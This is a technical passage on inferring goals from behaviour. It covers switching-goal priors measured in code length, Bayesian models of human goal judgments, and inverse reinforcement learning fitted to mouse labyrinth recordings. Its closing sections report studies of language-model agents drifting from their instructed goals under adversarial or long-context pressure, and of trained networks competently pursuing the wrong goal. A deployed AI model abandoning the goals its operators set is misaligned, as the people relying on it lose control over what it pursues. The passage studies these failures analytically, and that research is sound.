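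People expected the longer route after seeing indirect paths, and their confidence grew with each example. They were also more confident when the detours were larger, since larger detours are harder to explain as errors. M3's predictions correlated with these judgments at 0.96. M1 always predicted the direct route.

M2 could not make predictions for a new path without an extension. Baker and colleagues gave it a list of two goals, the marked goal and the possible subgoal, and let it learn how often the circle picked each one after a change. It could learn that the circle spent half its time on each goal but, as Baker explains, not their order. It therefore predicted arbitrary changes of goal from the new starting square, and its predictions had a correlation of only 0.54 with people's ratings.

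The same difference appears in the number of bits. Suppose a path has 16 moves and the goal changes once, from the subgoal to the final goal. With two goals on the list and a switching rate of 0.1, naming the sequence of goals takes 6.4 bits for each path. A composite goal, "go to this square and then to the marked goal", takes 7.1 bits to name one of the grid's 136 squares, and 1 more if half of the prior weight belongs to goals without a subgoal. For one path, the sequence of goals takes 1.6 fewer bits than the composite goal, but only because its list already contains the right square. For two paths, the composite goal takes fewer bits because it is named only once. For four paths, it takes 8.1 bits, compared with 25.8 for the sequences of goals.

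Describing the paths in this experiment took 57.8 fewer nats with M3 than with M2. That figure may understate the value of a lasting subgoal. Baker's formula averages over goals separately for each path, so under M3 the same subgoal has to be encoded again every time.

An earlier experiment shows how people weigh this evidence against a preference for simple goals. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, told 16 observers that a mouse had learned to run more or less directly to a piece of cheese. In one condition, it did so from four different starting points. In the other, it first ran to an unmarked point in the middle of the box each time. The first path was the same in both conditions, and observers who had seen only that path expected a direct route. Those who then saw the mouse return to the middle became more confident with every path that it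 would do so again. The accompanying model gives composite goals a lower prior weight than simple ones, so it also needs several paths before it favours the composite goal.

### Changes that follow a pattern

The usual switching prior penalises every change as if it were unpredictable, so the penalty is too large when changes are predictable, for example when a route always passes the same point, goals alternate on a timetable, or a robot returns to its charger whenever its battery is low.

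Suppose a triangle repeatedly moves five squares up, five right, five down and five left. Suppose also that the best move is always up for the red balloon, right for the green, down for the blue and left for the magenta. The triangle then pursues each balloon for five steps in a fixed order, and its goal changes 19 times in 100 steps. The table gives the code length of its moves in bits. The agent descriptions assume that the triangle makes no errors, except for the single-goal description, which has a free error rate.

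| Description | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fair die | 200 | 2,000 |
| One goal | 203 | 2,005 |
| Changing goal, learned rate | 106 | 1,042 |
| The same with a learned order of goals | 93 | 768 |
| Learned order and learned durations | 34 | 67 |
| One composite goal, a cycle | 10 | 10 |
| Device with a 20-step clock | 116 | 290 |

The switching agent with a learned rate does much better than a single-goal agent, but it does not capture the timetable. Over 100 steps, it uses 73 bits to encode when the goal changes and 30 bits to encode which balloon comes next. Learning how often the triangle pursues each balloon, as the extended M2 does, would not help, because the triangle pursues all four equally often.

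Learning transition probabilities reduces the 30 bits to 17. For each balloon, the observer counts how often each of the others has followed it, so the right successor has probability 1/3 the first time, then 2/4, 3/5 and so on. The timing still takes 73 bits, because the counts don't record how long a goal lasts. If the observer also learns a separate probability of a change for each number of steps the current goal has lasted, the timing takes only 15 bits.

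This calculation is easy because each move reveals the goal. If the moves did not reveal it, different sequences of goals would imply different counts, and the forward recursion could not merge those sequences.

The composite goal treats the whole cycle as one unchanging goal, which is to pursue the four balloons in a fixed order for the same number of steps each. Specifying one of the 24 possible orders takes 4.6 bits. Specifying a duration between 1 and 20 steps takes another 4.3 bits, and specifying that the goal is a cycle rather than some other kind takes 1 bit. The total does not grow with the length of the run. But the prior must include cycles before the run starts, or the goal is being fitted to the behaviour after the fact.

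The device in the table also keeps time, using a clock that counts to 20 and restarts, and it learns which move belongs to each reading. After 100 steps, each reading has occurred only five times, so the device's code is 10 bits longer than the switching agent's. After 1,000 steps, it is about 750 bits shorter. The test therefore favours the agent at 100 steps and the device at 1,000, because the agent's code needs extra bits for every change, while the device learns when the changes happen.

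Giving the agent the composite goal would reverse the verdict again. If the device is also given the cycle as a fixed list of moves, the margin returns to zero, as it did with the made-to-fit loops.

Changing the starting square can distinguish the two descriptions, because a triangle following a timed list of moves will end up in a different place, while one heading for particular places will change its moves to reach them. The third experiment used this kind of evidence, with indirect paths that converged on the same square from different starting points. Baker and colleagues relate it to equifinality, the psychologist Fritz Heider's term for reaching the same end by varying means, which he considered a mark of intention.

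Goals that depend on the situation need a different correction. Suppose a robot changes goal 19 times in 100 steps, and its battery light comes on before each change and at no other time. An observer who learns separate probabilities of change for when the light is on and off needs 7 bits to encode the timing of the changes, instead of 73. The forward recursion still works if these probabilities are fixed beforehand, because they depend only on something the observer can see. If the light is hidden, the changes look random and the observer needs separate bits to encode each one.

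### People knew that the figures were agents

In all three experiments, the instructions described the moving circles as intelligent aliens, and participants judged which goal an alien had, not whether it had one. The four models can't test whether it had one either, because none of them is a device model. M2's gain of 131.7 nats over M1 would raise an agent's margin over a device by the same amount, but we can't tell whether that margin would be positive without a device's code length for the same paths.

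Baker and colleagues described the missing comparison as work in progress. They proposed a two-level model that would first classify motion as intentional, animate or inanimate and then search for the best explanation of that kind. The 2018 test by Orseau and colleagues has a similar structure but does not use human judgments.

Some research on infants is more relevant to the question, because nobody can tell an infant that a moving circle is an agent. In experiments by Gergely, Csibra and colleagues, one group of infants repeatedly saw a circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object. When the obstacle was no longer in the way, these infants looked longer at the same curved jump than at a straight path, as if the unnecessary detour surprised them. A second group, which had seen the curved path without an obstacle, looked equally long at both paths.

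In their paper on the mouse, Baker and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a composite goal. If the circle takes a curved path for no visible reason, their model infers that the circle's goal may include passing through a point on the curve, so another curved path is unsurprising. They also mention that the second group may have been unsure whether the circle had a goal at all. Their model could not represent this because every hypothesis in it described an agent with a goal.

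## Switching-goal models fitted to recorded behaviour

In the maze studies, experimenters drew the paths and chose the candidate goals. With recorded behaviour, an observer has to estimate the goals from the movements. Researchers do this with inverse reinforcement learning methods, which search for a reward function that makes the observed actions nearly optimal. Most of these methods assume one fixed reward, but several newer ones let it change during a recording.

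Much of this work uses data from the same mice. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) left each mouse undisturbed overnight in a branching maze with 127 nodes. Ten mice were thirsty and could drink at the end of one branch. Another ten were not thirsty and had no water port. At each node, a mouse could stay, turn back, go left or go right, if the maze allowed it.

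The studies measure success by held-out log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that a model fitted to some of the recordings gives to the actions in the rest. With the sign reversed, this is the code length of those actions for a receiver who already has the fitted model. The difference between the scores of a model with goals and a model without them is therefore a margin in code length.

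### A reward that drifts

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward change gradually. They describe it with a few goal maps, each of which assigns a fixed reward to every node. The total reward of node s at time t is

r_t(s) = Σ_k c_k(t) · u_k(s)

where u_k is the k-th map and c_k(t) is its current weight. Each weight follows a random walk, so at every step it changes by a small amount drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero.

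Ashwood and colleagues selected 200 similar trajectories from the thirsty mice and 207 from the others, fitted the model to 80% of them and held out the rest. The selection removed roughly the first 25 trajectories of each thirsty mouse, recorded while it was still learning the maze. They chose the number of maps by held-out likelihood. For the thirsty mice, it did not improve noticeably beyond two maps, and for the others it was highest at two. The thirsty mice had a water map and a home map. The water port was the most rewarding place when they entered the maze, but home overtook it after about six seconds. The other mice had a home map and a map that rewarded exploring.

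In both groups, the method with a drifting reward predicted the held-out decisions much better than two methods with a fixed reward. The only comparison method without goals was a random policy, which corresponds to the die in the earlier examples.

The model fits a single set of weights to all the trajectories, aligned by time since the mouse entered the maze, so the smooth curves don't prove that any one mouse changed its goal gradually. If every mouse switched abruptly from water to home, but some after three seconds and others after nine, the shared weights would still shift slowly from one goal to the other.

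### A reward that jumps

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) replaced the drifting weights with a few separate reward functions, one for each goal. The next goal depends only on the current one, as in fixed share, but the switching probabilities can differ between goals. From several sets of animal recordings, Zhu and colleagues concluded that sudden steps describe changes of intention better than smooth variation.

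Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, introduced SWIRL, a model that adds two kinds of memory. The probability that an animal changes its goal depends on where it is, so a mouse can be more likely to switch just after drinking. The reward can also depend on earlier positions, which matters because the port gives water only once per visit.

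The first test of SWIRL used 200 simulated trajectories of 500 steps each, in which an agent on a small grid alternated between water and home. All four versions with changing rewards predicted the held-out trajectories better than a fixed reward did. But only the versions in which switching depended on location reliably identified which goal the agent was pursuing at each point, and only the version with both kinds of memory recovered the rewards accurately. Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the right goals.

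Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a small recurrent neural network to weight the goals at each step. The network keeps a running summary of the recording, so the chance of a change can depend on events far in the past. They tested the model on 238 trajectories from the thirsty mice, each 500 steps long, and on recordings of people steering a robot arm remotely. The table gives the held-out code lengths for different numbers of goals, presumably in nats per step.

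| Number of goals | Mice | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.871 | 2.522 |
| 2 | 0.760 | 1.813 |
| 3 | 0.646 | 1.430 |
| 4 | 0.587 | 1.166 |
| 5 | 0.546 | 0.969 |
| 6 | 0.521 | 0.824 |

For the mice, increasing the number of goals from one to three shortens the code length by 0.225 nats per step, or 112 nats over a trajectory. SWIRL's code length on the same data was 0.73 nats per step.

Sheng and colleagues chose three goals for the mice and named them water, home and exploration. They argue that the gains level off from four goals on, and using three also allowed a direct comparison with SWIRL. But the fourth goal still improves held-out log-likelihood by 0.059 nats per step, or about 30 nats per trajectory, so that measure alone would favour more than three goals. For the robot arm, they show results for four goals because the segments become too short to interpret with five or more. In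 both cases, the number of goals depends partly on which segments people can name.

The held-out scores may also overstate how well the model predicts. According to the paper, the network that weights the goals receives the current action along with the current position. If the held-out score uses these weights directly, the probability of an action depends on that action. Suppose there are two actions and two goals, and each goal gives a different action a probability of 0.9. The network can then always put its weight on the goal that fits, so whichever action occurs gets 0.9. These two probabilities add up to 1.8. Dividing them by 1.8 to make them sum to 1 adds log₂ 1.8 = 0.85 bits per step to the code length and gives each action a probability of 0.5, so the model predicts no better than a coin toss. This is a form of the free switching described earlier. The paper gives no formula for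 the held-out score, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The choice of network also seems to matter a great deal. A three-goal version that used a transformer, a different type of neural network, scored 0.871 on the mouse data, the same as a model with a single goal. This contradicts Sheng and colleagues' statement that all three types of network they tried improved steadily as the number of goals grew.

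### What gradual change costs

A system that is still learning, or that rewrites its own policy, may change a little at every step. A switching prior can describe this only as a series of jumps, and it penalises a small jump as much as a large one. A random-walk prior's penalty depends on the size of the change.

Suppose a robot passes the same fork 100 times. A right turn leads to a red balloon and a left turn to a blue one. Its reward for the red balloon grows slowly, so its probability of turning right rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.9. The switching agent has nine goals, which correspond to the probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and a switching rate of 0.02. Compared with no change, each switch then adds

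log₂(8 · 0.98/0.02) = 8.6 bits

The random-walk prior applies directly to the probability, with a standard deviation of 0.05 per step. Compared with no change, a change of size d adds

d²/(2 · 0.05²) = 200 · d² nats

or 288.5 · d² bits. The table shows five ways to describe the same gradual rise. The bits for the turns are averages, and the totals add each prior's penalty for the changes.

| Description | Turns | Total with switching prior | Total with random-walk prior |
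|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| One jump, from 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.1 | 96.7 | 134.3 |
| Three jumps of 0.2 | 84.6 | 110.5 | 119.3 |
| Eight jumps of 0.1 | 83.7 | 152.6 | 106.8 |
| Steady rise | 83.4 | Not on the list | 85.2 |

Under the switching prior, the shortest description is a single jump halfway through the run. An observer who took this literally would report a sudden change of mind, though the robot's probability never changed by more than 0.01 from one turn to the next. The random-walk prior favours the steady rise, because many small changes add far fewer bits than one large change. Computing the full code length would mean averaging over all nearby paths instead of picking one, which adds some bits to the 85.2 because the observer has to keep re-estimating the current probability.

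If the probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 in one step, the switching prior has the advantage instead. It still adds 8.6 bits, while the random-walk prior adds 185. Spreading the change over ten steps reduces the random-walk penalty to 18.5 bits but makes the predictions during those steps worse. An observer who doesn't know which kind of change to expect can give the two priors equal weight, which adds at most 1 bit more than the better prior alone.

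*Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) models both switching and gradually changing objectives in one framework. Mice catching crickets switched between a small number of objectives during a trial. As mice learned a labyrinth with cues, their inferred rewards changed gradually. The models predicted held-out actions in both experiments.

Behaviour can change gradually while the goal stays the same. A mouse that always wants water will make fewer errors as it learns the way, and a model that assumes perfect planning may represent this as a growing desire for water. At the fork, a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 could mean either that the robot values the red balloon more or that it has learned which way to turn. A larger maze provides more evidence for distinguishing these explanations. Learning should make errors rarer on practised routes, whatever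 the animal's goal, while a new reward should redirect the animal even on routes it knows well.

The environment can also change while the goal stays the same. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* uses recordings of mice that choose between two ports. One port gives water with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and after each trial there is a 0.02 chance that these probabilities swap. A mouse that moves to the other port after a swap probably still wants water. If the goals on the list are "left port" and "right port", a switching agent fitted to the recordings will change goals about every 50 trials. With water as the only goal, the observer needs a model of what the mouse believes about the ports.

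### Comparisons with models that have no goals

A study of this kind resembles an agent-versus-device test only if it compares changing goals with changing rules on the same held-out actions. The table shows how closely the three main studies match this design.

| Study | How the reward changes | Number of goals on the labyrinth data | Fixed reward as a comparison | Comparison without goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
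| Ashwood and colleagues | Gradual drift | Two per group | Yes | Random policy only |
| Ke and colleagues | Jumps that depend on location | Three | Yes | Two models with switching rules |
| Sheng and colleagues | Jumps that depend on the whole history | Three | Yes | None named |

The switching rules in the study by Ke and colleagues come from autoregressive hidden Markov models, which neuroscientists often use to divide animal behaviour into segments. Within each segment, a fixed rule predicts the next position from the current one, and a hidden Markov model selects the rule. In one of the two versions, the chance of a change of rule depends on position. In an agent-versus-device test, both versions would count as devices that can change.

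Ke and colleagues show that the two approaches can be almost the same. If each action leads with certainty to a different position, predicting the next position is equivalent to predicting the action. The model without goals then learns a policy directly, while SWIRL without memory derives its policy from a reward. Ke and colleagues write that this condition holds in the second of their two animal experiments, so the held-out scores there would be directly comparable.

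Even then, a comparison may not reveal whether the animal has goals, because the problem of made-to-fit goals returns. Suppose a rule gives action a the probability π(a|s) in position s, and no probability is zero. Define the reward as

r(s, a) = ln π(a|s)

SWIRL and similar methods assume that an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next position. The value of a position is the logarithm of the sum of e^Q over all actions. If the reward is ln π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the rule assigns to action a in position s, the sum is 1 and the value is 0 everywhere. Q then equals ln π(a|s), so the agent follows the rule exactly. Sheng and colleagues use a slightly different formula for the value, but a similar reward works there too.

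Each goal in their model can therefore imitate any table of rules. The 112 nats per trajectory are at most evidence that several tables describe the mice better than one, not that the tables come from goals. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) explicitly fits recurring patterns of behaviour first and then calculates the rewards from them, so the rewards help to interpret the predictions but do not improve them.

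Ashwood and colleagues' approach is more restrictive because their rewards depend only on position. A goal map has 127 numbers, while a table with four actions at every node has up to 381 free probabilities. If a goal map predicted new trajectories better than such a table, that would be real evidence for the agent description. But Ashwood and colleagues did not fit a table, and for a fair comparison the table would also have to change over time.

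Rosenberg and colleagues offer a possible benchmark for such a comparison. Their best models for predicting a mouse's choices leave about 1.24 bits of uncertainty per decision. The three-goal model of Sheng and colleagues leaves 0.93 bits per step, if their reported figures are in nats and are converted to bits. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because Rosenberg and colleagues count decisions at junctions, while Sheng and colleagues divide the recordings into steps that can also include waiting. To be compared, the models would have to predict the same sequence of actions. For the mice at the two ports, *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* provides another candidate for the device side. It uses controllers that move between a few internal states, fitting them to 126 trajectories and checking them on 33 others.

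*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that if the reward can change, the ambiguity between rewards can arise anew at every time step. One of its remedies is a prior that favours few changes of reward, but such a prior doesn't determine which of the rewards that fit a long segment is the right one.

### Goal drift in language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out a task by choosing actions over many steps, usually following written instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether such agents keep pursuing the goal in their instructions in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. In some tests, the environment presents competing goals. In others, the agent first pursues another goal as a means to an end and should then return to its main one. The drift score measures how far the agent's choices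 depart from a neutral baseline, and this departure can also be visible in the resulting profits.

All the agents Arike and colleagues evaluated tended to drift more from their goals when they had to adapt over a long period and when they were under adversarial pressure. More and less capable agents differed greatly in how well they kept to their goals. The researchers also found evidence that agents become more likely to repeat earlier patterns as the text they work from grows longer.

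*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) follows up on this work and argues that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals. It also cites Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson in which models run a simulated vending machine. Even capable models can fail catastrophically in runs of more than 20 million tokens (the units of text that models process). Such a failure may be a breakdown of competence rather than a change of goal, and a drift score alone would not show which occurred.

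A drift score can't be converted into a code length, because it summarises many choices in one number. A switching prior would need a record of each choice and the options available at the time. It would also need a list of goals, which is easier to get here than for mice because the experimenters know which goals they put into the instructions and the environment. It would also need a model of the environment that shows which option best serves each goal. The simulator could provide one, though the agent may have different beliefs about what its actions will do.

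In the tests with an intermediate goal, an agent can drift by failing to switch goals when it should. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices that serve the intermediate goal. It should then return to its main goal, but it makes 20 more choices of the same kind. Each step has two options, one for each goal. The table compares three descriptions, each averaged over all error rates.

| Description | Code length in bits |
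|---|---|
| One unchanging goal, not known beforehand | 5.4 |
| A device that learns how often each option occurs | 5.4 |
| An agent that pursues the goal it should have at each step | 42.4 |

The third description predicts the choices worse than a coin flip would, so the observer can tell that the agent failed to return to its main goal. An observer using a switching prior detects no change, however, because all 40 choices fit the same goal. The first two descriptions have the same code length, so the observer can't tell from these choices whether the goal persisted or the agent was acting out of habit. The tendency to repeat earlier patterns makes habit a serious alternative. The experimenters could separate the two by changing the task so that the intermediate goal requires a different kind of choice.

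### Tests on trained networks

Nobody appears to have published an agent-versus-device test that applies a switching prior to the behaviour of a trained network. The closest published work is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which studied networks that remain competent in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal. The networks were trained to play simple video games, but the agent-versus-device test used scripted paths through a 20-by-20 grid, some of which imitated the networks' behaviour. Laurent Orseau, who helped develop the 2018 test, ran this experiment, and the paper states that it did not use the switching prior.

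The agent hypotheses included every accessible cell as a possible goal, plus the intended goal, which could vary from path to path. Under the device hypotheses, the system reacted to the kind of cell ahead, as in 2018. The margins below are differences between the published code lengths, in nats.

| Scripted path | Agent | Device | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 15.1 |
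| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 15.9 |
| Moves at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | −3 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 20.0 |

The three purposeful paths count as agents, including the one that heads for the wrong place. The random path counts as a device, with a published agent probability of 0.07. If this path had 50 random moves, the most the script allowed, describing it as rolls of a die would take 69.3 nats, so "neither" would be a better verdict.

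Langosco and colleagues trained a network that would be a natural subject for a switching prior. It played a game that rewarded it only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the network still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Langosco and colleagues describe this as one goal, to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. A switching agent would alternate between a key goal and a chest goal. One could compare the code lengths of these two descriptions with that of a device.

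The game could serve as the environment model, but an observer would still have to calculate the best action for each goal in every situation the network met. Langosco and colleagues warn that this computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define. On their grid, with up to 400 cells as goals, switching would add little computation. However, each change could take up to 8.6 bits to name the new goal, plus the bits for its timing.
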